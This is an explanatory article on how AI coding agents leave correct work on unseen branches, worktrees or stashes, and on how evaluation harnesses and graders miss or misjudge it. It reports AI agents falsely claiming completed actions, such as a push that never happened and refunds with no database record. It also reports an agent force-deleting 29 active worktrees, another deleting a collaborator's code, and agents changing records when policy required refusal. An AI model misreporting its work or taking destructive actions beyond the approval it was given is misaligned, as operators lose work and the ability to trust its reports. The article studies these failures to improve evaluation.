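# Correct work by AI agents that evaluators and operators do not see

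## What a run leaves behind and what a verdict is based on

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to read files, run commands, edit documents or click through web pages. It stops when it judges the task finished or when its time runs out. An artifact is anything the agent produces that somebody asked for, such as a code change, a document, a database record or a calendar entry. Sometimes an agent produces a correct artifact that the person or program checking the run never sees. The artifact may be outside the place where the task needs it, which is called misplaced work, or it may be in the right place while the checker looks elsewhere.

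Suppose an operator (the person or team that sets the task and will use the result) runs a web shop whose checkout page crashes when a customer leaves the discount field empty. The agent finds and corrects the faulty line, adds a test, sees it pass and commits the change to a new branch, a separate line of development within the same code repository. In its last message, it says the fix works. A reviewer opens the main branch, from which the shop runs, and finds the old code. As far as the reviewer can tell, the agent did nothing and falsely claimed to have fixed the bug.

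*Stopped pushing to main branch on GitHub*, a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a very similar case. The user describes connecting a chat to the main branch, giving prompts, deploying the site and seeing no changes. The agent had been creating a new branch and pushing its work there. When the user asked it to push to main, the agent replied that it had, but main still showed nothing from that day. The session therefore contained both real work on another branch and a claim of a push that never reached main, and anyone looking only at main would have seen no difference between them.

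### The transcript and the final state

A run leaves two kinds of evidence, a transcript and a final state. The transcript records all the messages, tool calls and tool results from the run. The final state is everything in the environment when the run ends, including files, branches, databases and application records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome, Anthropic's word for the final state, is whether a reservation exists in the database.

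An agent's closing message often disagrees with the state its run leaves behind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a company's database. Advani sorted the closing messages of the runs that ended in the wrong state by typical phrases. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent closed by claiming it had completed an action, such as a refund that the database had no record of. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently, the share was 3%. The work in these failed runs was missing or wrong, so the figures don't estimate how often agents misplace good work, but they are a reason not to judge a run by its last message.

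The rest of the transcript is more useful than its ending. In the web shop case, it contains the command that created the branch and the name the agent gave the branch, so a reviewer who read the tool calls would find the fix in a minute.

Two more terms complete the picture. A grader is the program, model or person that turns the evidence into a verdict. A harness is the software that starts the agent, gives it tools, collects its work and calls the grader. (Anthropic splits this into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs and scores the tests.)

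### What the grader reads

Each grader, as Anthropic puts it, evaluates "some portion" of the transcript or the outcome. A little notation brings out what follows from this. Write the final state as a list of components,

s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ),

with one component for each branch, folder, database table or calendar. Let I(s) be the inspected state, the components that the grader reads before giving its verdict, and let g be the rule it applies to them. The verdict is then

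V = g(I(s)).

If two runs end in states s and s′ with I(s) = I(s′), they get the same verdict, whatever the remaining components contain.

The reviewer of the web shop reads only the main branch, which is exactly as it was before the agent started. An agent that had idled for an hour would have left it in the same condition. Improving g, whether through more careful review or a longer test suite, would not help the reviewer tell the two runs apart without reading something besides the main branch.

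*Background Agent Reports Success, But No Changes in PR*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a real counterpart to the idle agent. A user's agent worked for about an hour and reported completion, and the interface showed 1,840 added lines. The user opened the new branch but could not find the new files, and GitHub, which hosted the code, listed the branch and main as identical. Someone who checks only main cannot tell this run from one whose fix sits on another branch, so they have to check the other branch too.

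Benchmarks differ a good deal in what they inspect. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that five of them use. OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, examines the final state of a virtual machine and its applications. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in ServiceNow, a business application. AssistantBench compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, so it would have nothing to compare if an agent saved a perfect answer to a file but never stated it. Dong and colleagues therefore treat a score as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of capability.

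Some graders do not read the final state directly. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the transcript and returns pass or fail, so its only evidence about the database is the tool results preserved in the transcript. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored the same 2,160 tau2-bench episodes with such a judge and with the benchmark's own method, which compares the final database and the required actions with a correct answer. The two agreed on 56.2% of episodes. Random variation cannot explain the gap, because the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice. Reading the transcript instead of the database is probably not the whole explanation either, because the judge also lacked the correct answer that the benchmark's method used. Im had shortened long tool results for the judge, but restoring the full text for 120 episodes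 barely changed the judge's agreement with human labels.

### Where the work is and where the grader looks

The required location is where the task, or the person who will use the work, requires the artifact to be. The inspected state is what the grader checks, and it may not include the required location. A correct artifact can therefore be in both, in the required location only, in the inspected state only, or in neither.

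In the easiest case, the agent leaves its work in the required location and the grader checks that location. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, aims for this when a task changes data. According to Anthropic, it checks the site's backend to confirm, for example, that an order exists, rather than relying on a confirmation page. The verdict is then as reliable as the grader's test of the work.

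An agent can also put its work where the task needs it while the grader looks somewhere else. If the agent fails as a result, the error is the evaluator's. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests assume a particular path, an agent can satisfy the request as written and still fail. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, counts a failed check against the agent only if, among other conditions, the agent could have known what the check expected and the snapshot of the final state contains enough to decide it. When the judge cannot decide a check, the run stays unscored. That seems right whenever the task requires work in a place the grader does not inspect, because the grader then has no basis for a verdict.

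In the web shop, the agent's work is outside the required location, which is the only place the reviewer reads. The failure is real because customers still get the crash. A developer's field entry of 7 April, *the wrong worktree problem*, describes such a case. A program was trying to run files under a path that did not exist on the local machine, and the agent wrote a sensible fix that translated such paths into real ones. It put the fix and its test in a worktree (an extra working directory attached to the same repository) that somebody had set up for an investigation. The tests passed there, giving the agent confidence that the developer calls "earned locally and false globally", but the product remained broken.

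The agent then reverted its two edits, applied the fix in the live directory and reran the tests there. Only the location changed, while the diagnosis and fix stayed the same, so the first attempt is not good evidence that the agent could not fix path bugs. An agent in *STAGE-Claw* (2026) failed in a similar way outside code when it wrote good calendar information to a file but created no calendar events.

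In the last combination, the agent does the work in the wrong place and the grader accepts it anyway. For example, the reviewer of the web shop might read the change on the new branch, like it and close the ticket. The code is fine, but the shop still crashes. A judge that relies on the transcript can make the same mistake. Advani tried five judge models with several kinds of prompt, and none separated false claims of success from true ones well. The best result on tau2-bench was an AUROC of 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The judges relied on confident closing language. An agent that has fixed a bug on the wrong branch will sincerely use the same language, so there is little reason to expect such a judge to notice that the fix is in the wrong place.

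Im found a related weakness. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had changed the database when the policy required a refusal, for instance by cancelling a reservation at the end of a polite conversation. The judge passed all 11, and a stronger model still passed 6. The parallel is limited because these agents did the wrong thing, rather than the right thing in the wrong place, but the episodes show that a well-conducted conversation can earn a pass even when the database is wrong.

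### Ability and delivery

A false negative is a verdict of failure on a run that did what the evaluator set out to measure, and a false positive is a verdict of success on a run that did not. Both terms therefore depend on what the evaluator set out to measure. For agents, this could be at least two things: whether the agent can do this kind of work, or whether it delivered this piece of work. The table applies both questions to each of the four combinations.

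| Where the correct work is | What the grader reads | Verdict | As an answer to "did the agent deliver this?" | As an answer to "can the agent do this?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required location | Required location | Pass | Right | Right |
| Required location | Another place | Fail | False negative | False negative |
| Elsewhere | Required location only | Fail | Right | False negative |
| Elsewhere | The place where the work lies, or the agent's account of it | Pass | False positive | Right |

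When the work is misplaced, a single pass or fail will be wrong on one of the two questions. A better grader can't fix this, so the evaluator has to choose one question or report a separate result for each.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for web tasks that gives both a process score for how well the agent executed the task and a separate outcome verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider it done. On the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 64.9% of tasks by the process score and 48.6% by the outcome verdict. On WebTailBench, it succeeded in 63.5% and 39.9%. Most of that gap presumably comes from obstacles such as login walls and sold-out products, since the process score does not penalize the agent for what it could not control. The process score is not a pure measure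 of ability, because it deducts points for avoidable mistakes, and a wrong branch that the agent chose for itself would likely count as one.

Sometimes the harness, rather than the model, chooses the wrong location. In *Lost edits / work*, a Cursor user complained that the agent's edits were landing in a separate worktree, and the reply acknowledged that the editor could switch to worktree mode without any clear action by the user. Whether this counts against "the agent" depends on whether the term includes the harness. Anthropic uses it to mean the model and the harness working together, and by that definition the product has a defect even if the model made no mistake. Someone choosing between models would want to disregard the incident.

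Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that when a tight computing budget stops an agent before it finishes, the validity of its score depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure general ability, the limit makes the measurement invalid. If it is supposed to measure that model with that budget, the score is accurate but may not carry over to other conditions.

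They also answer the objection that outcomes are what matter in the real world. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, which a record of one result does not do. For misplaced work, both sides seem right, but about the needs of different people. The owner of the crashing shop needs the fix on the main branch today. Somebody deciding whether to use the agent for the next hundred bugs needs to know whether it would still fail with a different setting or one more sentence in the instructions.

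If the operator needed the change on main, the agent in the web shop run did not deliver it. The reviewer's verdict is then correct, and the remedy is to move the work to main. The run is still modest evidence that the agent can repair checkout code, since it did so once but agents vary from one attempt to the next. A failure mark would be a false negative about that skill, though it might be fair evidence about the agent's ability to put work where the operator asked. An agent that used the wrong branch every week despite clear instructions would have a real deficiency.

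All of this assumes that the fix was required to be on main. If the operator's team expects agents to leave their work on a branch for review, the fix was in the right place and the reviewer was wrong to open only main. The failure would then be a false negative on both questions. This arrangement is fairly common. GitHub's coding agent used to open a draft pull request, a formal proposal to merge a change, as soon as it started work. Since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), it can work on a branch without opening one, and operators who want a pull request from the start have to ask for it.

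## Where finished code can sit in a Git repository

In the web shop, the fix was on a branch that the reviewer did not open. Git, the program that most software teams use to record the history of their code, can store a correct change in several other places too, and each of the usual ways of looking at a repository shows only some of them.

### Following one fix through Git

Suppose this time that the agent works in the operator's own project folder. It corrects the faulty line of the checkout page and writes a test in a new file. So far, both changes exist only in files on the disk. To record them in the project's history, the agent has to make a commit, a saved snapshot of the project with a short message. It first runs git add, which places the chosen files in the index, Git's draft of the next commit. HEAD is Git's name for the commit that the files in the current folder are based on.

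Most people check on their work with git status. According to Git's manual, this command lists files that differ between HEAD and the index, files that differ between the index and the folder, and untracked files, which Git is not yet recording. The checkout page was in the last commit, so git status lists it as modified and git diff prints the corrected line. The test is untracked, so git status lists it but git diff does not, and an operator who reads only the diff sees a fix without a test. A benchmark that collects an agent's work as a diff can miss new files in the same way. Once the agent runs git add, the corrected line also disappears from the plain git diff, because the folder and the index match.

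Most projects also have a `.gitignore` file, which lists files that Git should ignore, such as build output and files containing passwords. If the agent saves its test in a folder on that list, `git status` omits it unless the operator adds the `--ignored` option. Anyone who opens the folder can see the test, but an ordinary commit won't include it.

The agent might instead stash the fix, which sets aside the changes to tracked files and returns those files to their last committed version. Developers do this when they need to switch branches for something urgent. If the agent then runs out of time, the old checkout page stays in place, and git status counts stashed changes only with the --show-stash option. Stashing leaves untracked files in place by default, so the operator could find a new test but no sign of the fix it tests.

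After an agent commits everything, `git status` prints "nothing to commit, working directory clean", as shown in UCSB Library's *Tracking Changes* (2023), a Git lesson for beginners. An operator can learn very little from this message about what the agent did, because it also appears if the agent did nothing, committed to another branch or saved its work in an ignored folder.

The operator can look for the commit with git log, which by default lists only HEAD and the commits that led up to it. The lesson says the command lists all the commits in a repository, which is true of a beginner's project with a single branch. A fix on another branch does not appear in the list, and an operator who believes the list is complete will conclude that the fix was never made. Adding --all includes the other branches.

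All of this happens on one machine. To share the fix, the agent pushes its branch to the remote, the copy of the repository on a hosting site such as GitHub. The site then lists the branch, but the pull-request page doesn't show it until somebody opens a pull request. After a merge, the site's main branch contains the fix, but the operator's folder doesn't change until the operator pulls the new version.

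The table applies when the operator has main checked out in the project folder and runs each command there without options. In the rows for pushed work and pull requests, the agent's commit is on a separate branch.

| State of the fix | Project folder | git status | git diff | git log | Pull-request page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, uncommitted | Yes | Yes | Yes, until staged with git add | No | No |
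| New, untracked | Yes | Name only | No | No | No |
| Ignored | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stashed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Committed on the current branch | Yes | At most a count of unpushed commits | No | Yes | No |
| Committed on another branch | No | No | No | No | No |
| Committed in a worktree | Only in the worktree's own folder | No | No | No | No |
| Pushed to the remote | No | No | No | No | No |
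| In an open pull request | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Merged on the hosting site | After a pull | No | No | After a pull | Yes, among the closed requests |

An operator could check all five views and still miss a fix that is stashed, on another branch, in a worktree or pushed without a pull request. Git can list all of these with git stash list, git branch --all and git worktree list, but people tend to run these commands only when they already suspect something is there. Even git branch --all omits a branch that an agent pushed from another machine until the operator fetches from the remote.

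### Why agents work in separate folders

Git has had worktrees since 2015, but few developers used them until recently. GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* attributes their new popularity to AI, because developers now run many agent sessions in parallel. Two agents in one folder can overwrite each other's files, and a half-finished edit by one can break the other's tests. Worktrees give each agent its own folder and branch. New sessions in GitHub's Copilot app start in a worktree by default. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, the desktop app of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, automatically creates one for every new session.

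Worktrees also help operators. Travis Media's *Why Claude Code Keeps Creating Git Worktrees* points out that a developer often has a local copy of the site running from the project folder, and that it would reload or crash with each edit if the agent worked there too. But when the agent finishes, the operator sees no changes on the running site, because the work is on a branch in a folder that nobody has open. A worktree is a complete copy of the project's tracked files, so the operator can start the site from there and inspect the result before merging.

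Worktrees of the same repository share their branches, but each has its own HEAD, according to Git's manual. Once an agent commits in its worktree, the operator can reach the commit from the main folder by naming the branch. Uncommitted work exists only in the worktree's folder. Git also refuses to check out one branch in two worktrees at once, so if the operator has the main branch checked out, an agent in a worktree normally has to use a different branch. The agent's commits won't be on main until somebody merges them, so the operator may not see the work even if the agent made no mistake.

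Claude Code adds some separation of its own. It places worktrees in a subfolder of the project, and Anthropic recommends listing that subfolder in .gitignore so that its contents don't appear as untracked files in the main folder. This also removes the only trace of the worktree that git status would have shown. While a session is in a worktree, Claude Code blocks edits to files in the main folder, so an agent that realises the operator needs the fix there has to leave the worktree first. New worktrees also start from the remote's default branch unless the user changes a setting. They therefore lack any commits the operator has not pushed, and the agent may repair an older version of the code than the one the operator has.

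### Agents that changed folders in Cursor

An operator who didn't ask for a worktree may not know that one exists. In *Lost edits / work*, Cursor switched to worktree mode without warning the user. The agent's edits seemed to be missing from the project folder, and when the user tried to reconcile that folder with the worktree by hand, large unrelated differences appeared.

Cursor's staff called this a known issue and advised users to check before each session that a dropdown menu below the chat was set to "Local". The menu disappeared once a chat had started, leaving a small branch icon next to the model's name as the only sign of worktree mode. At that time, users could not turn worktrees off altogether. The workaround probably helped people who had read the thread, but users who didn't know the mode existed had no reason to look for the icon.

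In *Worktree lost when model switches*, kmx reported the opposite problem. The user had deliberately chosen worktree mode and was running several agents side by side. When the user's paid allowance ran out, Cursor moved the session to another model, the worktree indicator disappeared, and changes began to appear in the main folder. This was also misplaced work by the definition used here, because the operator wanted the changes kept out of that folder. A staff member could not reproduce the problem in a newer version. Elsewhere on the forum, though, staff acknowledged that an agent could lose its binding to one worktree and move to another for no clear reason. They suggested watching for this and telling the agent to go back.

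Cursor has since redesigned worktrees, which in version 3 require an explicit command, either /worktree for a single task or /best-of-n for giving the same task to several models. Staff confirmed in *Can I still start Cloud Agents / Worktrees from the Sidebar?* that the old dropdown was gone. An editor session should therefore no longer enter worktree mode without the user noticing, although this is not a confirmed fix for the original bug. The evidence of a fix is weaker for the lost bindings. Staff said in kmx's thread that they had completely rebuilt worktrees, but a user of version 3.0.16 then reported a worse problem.

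### How overlooked work becomes lost work

That user had two agents in two worktrees, and both had completed their assignments. When the user asked for adjustments, one agent found its folder almost empty, and git status listed nearly the whole repository as deleted. Nobody had committed the work, so the agents had to redo it. Staff asked whether Cursor's periodic clean-up might be the cause. By default, it ran every six hours and deleted the oldest worktrees above a limit of 20 per workspace or 50 gigabytes in total. The thread ends with that question, so the cause remains unknown.

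Users in *Cursor deletes active git worktree regulary* also reported deletions, and one of them thought Cursor's clean-up was the most likely cause. That is plausible, because according to Cursor's *Worktrees*, the editor now keeps only the newest 25 worktrees on a machine, and worktrees the user made by hand count towards the limit. The documentation lists no exemption for uncommitted work, whereas Claude Code's automatic clean-up doesn't delete worktrees that contain any. An operator who doesn't know that a finished fix is in a worktree won't commit it or raise the limit in time.

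Agents can also delete worktrees. *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes an incident at the software company Mergify. Gaubert had accumulated around 30 worktrees over a few weeks of using Claude Code and asked the agent to remove a stale one. Its folder no longer existed, but Git still recorded the main branch as checked out there, so Gaubert couldn't check it out anywhere else. The agent removed that worktree and offered to clean up the others that were no longer needed. Gaubert replied "Yeah go ahead", expecting it to pick out the stale ones and perhaps show a list. The agent instead ran a loop that removed every worktree, deleting all 29 active ones within thirty seconds.

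Git guards against this by default. According to its manual, it removes a worktree only if the worktree has no untracked files and no modified tracked files. The --force option skips this check. The agent had used --force for the first removal, of a worktree whose folder no longer existed, and kept the option in the loop.

Afterwards the agent pointed out that the branches still existed, but they didn't contain the missing work. Git keeps commits in a store that all the worktrees share, and a branch is only a pointer to one of those commits, so deleting a worktree's folder affects neither. The uncommitted edits had existed only as files in the deleted folders, and Gaubert had no stash to restore them from. The reflog couldn't recover them either, because it records only the commits that Git's pointers used to point to.

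Much of what Gaubert lost was half-finished, so the incident is not a case of overlooked correct work. But a finished fix that nobody had committed would also have been lost, as the Cursor user's was. Committing protects work well but not completely, because if a user leaves a Claude Code session and chooses to remove its worktree, the tool deletes the branch along with the folder. Ignored files can be lost even without --force, because Git treats a worktree that contains them as clean. A report that an agent saved in an ignored folder would be deleted with the worktree.

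### Pull requests that nobody reviews

A fix in an open pull request is much less likely to be lost, because it is listed by title on the hosting site, where anyone with access can find it. It still has no effect on the web shop until somebody merges it, and sometimes nobody looks at it.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. The projects merged 71.48% of them. The researchers drew a random sample of 600 from the rest, balanced across the five agents, and sorted the 562 they could still open by the main reason for rejection.

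| Level of the problem | Pull requests | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 228 | No meaningful human response; at most, bots took some action |
| Pull request | 188 | 142 duplicates, 24 unwanted features, 13 without functional content, 7 with a wrong task description, 2 on the wrong branch |
| Code | 133 | 99 failed automated builds or tests, 19 incorrect, 15 incomplete |
| Agent | 13 | 9 did not follow reviewers' instructions, 4 licence problems |

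The 228 pull requests without a meaningful response make up 38% of the sample, or 41% of those the researchers could sort. They are the largest group, but not the "majority" described in the paper's summary. The share may differ among all unmerged pull requests, because the sample gives each agent similar weight, while OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests.

Not all 228 were necessarily good work that went to waste. Nobody assessed the code in public, so some of it was probably wrong, and a maintainer can read a pull request, dislike it and close it without commenting. Ehsani and colleagues establish that the closing of a pull request is often no evidence of its quality. An evaluator who treats "not merged" as "incorrect" would be guessing in about two fifths of these cases. The changes in the duplicates may also have reached the project another way. In one case, a maintainer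 had combined several code changes in a single later pull request.

Only two of the rejected pull requests were on the wrong branch. The study could include only work for which somebody had opened a pull request, so it missed any fix left on a forgotten branch or in a worktree. The low count therefore doesn't show that agents rarely misplace code.

*Why do you fail me, Mr. Bot?*, a University of Waterloo course project by Ahmed, Waheed and Souati, used the same collection. They had two language models label 7,646 failed pull requests, and the most common label was low priority, with 2,622. These labels are weak evidence because the models agreed on only 44.7% of the cases. The paper's simple counts are more reliable. The failed group includes 376 pull requests that had stayed open without activity for more than 180 days. Failure rates were similar for agents' pull requests (22.79%) and people's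 (19.70%).

### A repository that changes during the run

While a pull request waits, other people keep changing the code around it. The code can also change during a single coding session. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that 59.0% of the real session records they analysed contained repository changes attributed to the user.

The records come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log them in public repositories. Users wrote all of the committed code in 25.0% of the sessions and shared the writing with the agent in another 33.9%. These add up to 58.9%, so the figure from Tan and colleagues presumably counts sessions in which a person wrote at least some of the committed lines. It doesn't show how often people edit during an agent's task. Developers who opt in to public logging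 are also early adopters, and others may work differently. Still, an agent that assumes nobody else is changing the repository will often be wrong.

Work can end up in the wrong place when the agent and the operator share a folder, because they also share its HEAD. Suppose the agent confirms at the start that the web shop's folder is on main. While it runs its tests, the operator switches the folder to a feature branch. The agent's next commit goes to the feature branch, despite its earlier check. Separate worktrees prevent this accident, which is a good reason to accept their inconvenience.

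Experiments so far give little reason to expect agents to notice such changes. While an agent was working on a task, Tan and colleagues inserted small edits under the user's name that conflicted with the task. Across nine models, the share of solved tasks fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Small edits that didn't conflict with the task made almost no difference in the seven models tested, so interruption alone does not explain the drop. Of the failed runs the researchers examined, 63.3% ended with the conflicting code still in place.

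In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes. They saved an agent's session partway through a task and continued it twice from that point, once undisturbed and once after a relevant change to the code, the tools, the requirements or the available evidence. All 17 systems did worse after the change. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of those with a change. In ten of the scenarios, the agent had evidence about an earlier state of the project and had to recheck it before relying on it, as the agent in the web shop would have to recheck its branch. No system earned any credit on these scenarios under the main measure, which requires success both with and without the change unless the agent had already finished.

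An agent can also remove correct work that was already where it needed to be. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, a collaborator added a programming interface to Django, a web framework, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a different problem there. The agent first used the new interface, then deleted it while making its own fix. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work revealed that it was missing.

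## How the collection step decides what a code grader sees

In benchmarks for coding agents, the harness normally finds the agent's changes and turns them into a patch, a text listing which lines to add and remove. The grader then tests the patch. If the harness leaves out a correct change, the agent gets no credit for it.

SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that developers reported and fixed on GitHub. As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. The harness later checks the agent's patch by running tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission consists of the task's name, the model's name and the text of the patch. The official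 grader therefore does not receive the folder in which the agent worked or any other branches in it.

### Stopping the run

Correct work can fail to reach the grader if the run ends before the agent submits it. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic* documents a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in which the agent submits its own patch by printing a set phrase followed by the output of `git diff`. By default, the agent has 250 steps. An agent that fixes the bug at step 249 and uses the last step to rerun the tests has presumably submitted nothing, although the corrected file is still in its folder. A harness that extracted the change itself after the run would find the fix.

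Under this arrangement, the agent also chooses what to compare. It can submit a fix from anywhere in the repository if it runs `git diff` in the right worktree or names the right branches. But if it commits the fix and then runs plain `git diff`, the patch is empty.

Some runs fail earlier because the harness can't use what the model writes. Brand and Denain found that some models were often unable to call the tools in their setup, so those runs failed. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent, the simple agent it runs with every model, are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 relies on tool calls. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after the research organisation upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026. All three changed at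 once, so it's hard to know which mattered most. In most such cases, the harness probably prevents the work rather than hiding it, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### One fix in six places

Suppose a harness starts the web shop's agent in the main folder, with the main branch checked out, and records the current commit as A. In each of six runs, the agent makes the same correct fix to the checkout bug, and the runs differ only in where it leaves the fix. In the second run, the fix is a new file that the shop loads automatically. In the fourth, the agent commits the fix to another branch and then switches the folder back to main. In the sixth, it works in a worktree next to the main folder and leaves the main folder unchanged.

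The harness could follow any of four rules:

- **Plain diff.** Run `git diff` in the main folder.
- **Diff from the current commit.** Run `git add -A` to stage everything, then `git diff --cached HEAD`.
- **Diff from the starting commit.** Stage everything, then run `git diff --cached A`.
- **Tests in the folder.** Extract nothing and run the tests in the main folder as the agent left it.

| Where the agent left the fix | Plain diff | Diff from the current commit | Diff from the starting commit | Tests in the folder |
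|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a tracked file | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| New untracked file | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Commit on the current branch | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| Commit on another branch | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stash | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Separate worktree | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Plain diff shows only unstaged edits to tracked files, so it finds only the first fix. Staging everything adds the new file but still misses the committed fix, because HEAD moved forward when the agent committed and the harness compares the fix with itself. Comparing with A includes that fix too, since A does not move when the agent commits. The tests find the same three fixes because those fixes are in the files on disk.

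An agent that had solved all six tasks would score one out of six with plain diff, two with a diff from the current commit, and three with either of the other rules. With plain diff, the harness would receive an empty patch from five of the runs, the same as it would receive from an agent that had done nothing.

Whether the harness finds the fix on the other branch depends on the agent's last Git command. If the agent had stayed on the new branch, its files would still be in the main folder, and both the tests and the diff from A would find the fix. Switching back to main is considerate in a shared folder, but it keeps the harness from finding the agent's work.

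Ignored files are an exception to the second row. `git add -A` skips them, so if the project's `.gitignore` covers the new file, neither staging rule collects it. The tests in the folder can still use it. The harness could force Git to add ignored files, but the patch would then fill up with build output and perhaps passwords.

A mixture of states may be harder to diagnose than any single one. If the agent commits half of the fix to main and leaves the other half uncommitted, a diff from the current commit contains only the second half. The patch isn't empty, so nothing suggests a collection problem, and when the tests fail, the agent appears to have written a bad fix.

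Of the three rules that produce a patch, the diff from the starting commit loses the least of the agent's work, and it seems the best default for a benchmark in which nobody else touches the repository. It is less suitable for a folder that people share with the agent, because it also collects any commits those people make to the same branch during the run. Staging everything has a drawback too, because it puts the agent's scratch files and logs in the patch.

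### A check with the wrong reference

A harness that doesn't extract a patch may still need to compare commits, and the same mistakes can then make finished work look absent. In *Error!! Failed Successfully*, Beni describes a case with MissionControl, a bot that takes coding tasks by chat message, starts a Claude Code session and opens pull requests. Beni had asked for a web app for planning group trips, deployed to the hosting service Vercel. Two attempts ran out of time with nothing committed. The third ended normally after nine minutes, but the bot reported "No commits produced despite success claim". Beni opened the site anyway and found a working app. The agent had committed 7,466 lines of code in 21 files.

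When the session ended, the harness ran `git rev-list --count main..HEAD`, which counts the commits in HEAD's history that are not in main's. The count was zero. Vercel's command-line tool had also left uncommitted cache files in the folder. The harness had a rescue routine that staged and committed any forgotten work, but it made this commit only after the count. Beni calls the incident a race condition and says the count also used the wrong reference.

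The wrong reference seems to be the more important fault. The app was already in a commit before the harness started counting, so a correct comparison would have found it without a rescue. Beni doesn't say exactly what was wrong with the reference. For example, the command would return zero if the agent's commit were already on main, or if HEAD pointed to another branch.

Running the rescue first might have produced a pass, but the number of commits is a poor measure of whether the work exists. By Beni's account, the rescue commit would have contained only cache files, which an agent that had written no code could also leave behind.

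Beni responded by changing the agent's instructions. The agent must now build the project before committing and deploy a preview if the project uses Vercel, and it must not merge into main or stage everything at once. These rules are sensible, but they don't correct the order of the check or its reference. The rescue routine stages everything itself, so instructions to the agent don't affect it. Unless Beni also changed the harness, the same false failure could happen again.

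This is one developer's account of their own tool, so it is evidence that the error can occur, but not of how common it is. The verdict was a false negative about both the agent's ability and what it delivered, because the task asked for a deployed app and the app was online.

### Applying the patch and running the tests

SWE-bench tests a patch in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the original code. This prevents anything strange the agent did to its own machine from affecting the test, but it also leaves out every change that isn't in the patch. If the fix depends on a package the agent installed or a record it added to a database, the tests will probably fail. The patch can also omit images, because an ordinary `git diff` records only that a binary file has changed, not its contents.

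If the patch is empty, the harness runs no tests and counts the task separately from those it graded. A high count of empty patches is a good reason to look for misplaced work, but agents sometimes submit nothing on purpose. Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab gave agents code that already contained another agent's incorrect fix, and told them to fix the problem or abstain if it was solved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted an empty patch in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%. These agents had misjudged the existing code, so a search of other branches would have found no misplaced work.

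A non-empty patch still has to apply to the clean copy. It includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, which Git uses to find the right place. If the harness compared the agent's work with a different commit from the one in the container, those lines may not match. In the mixed case above, the second half of the fix might edit a line that the first half added, and Git would look for a line that isn't in the clean copy.

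SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which reproduces the official source code, shows that the harness tries up to four commands in turn to apply a patch. The last command tolerates some mismatch in the surrounding lines. Between attempts, the harness restores the original files, because a failed attempt can leave part of the patch behind and cause the next command to fail. If all four fail, it checks whether the patch is in place anyway. The version for Modal, a cloud computing service, tries only two commands and has no final check, so the same patch could in principle be tested on an evaluator's own machine but cause an error in the cloud.

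Patches that don't apply, containers that don't start and runs that time out all count as errors. These errors are easy to overlook because the harness prints a line such as "40 ran successfully, 0 failed" during a run. The guide explains that the "failed" figure includes only crashes of the harness itself, so a patch that could not be applied is counted among the 40.

The harness also searches its logs for signs of a broken environment, such as a browser that would not start or a lack of memory. It labels these cases, but the label doesn't change the score, so a correct patch tested on a broken machine still counts against the agent. The developers chose this so that the classification could not remove a task from a run. This is a reasonable precaution, since an evaluator who could drop failures afterwards could inflate the score. But a reader who sees only the final percentage won't know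 how many failures had nothing to do with the patch.

Even a corrected patch may never reach the tests. The harness stores each result under the run name and task, so if an evaluator submits a new patch under the old run name, the harness returns the old result. An evaluator who found a missing commit and rebuilt the patch could then wrongly conclude that the fix didn't work. Changing the run name avoids this. When the tests do run, a correct fix can still fail, for instance because they call a function by a name that the task never mentioned.

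### Reading the test log

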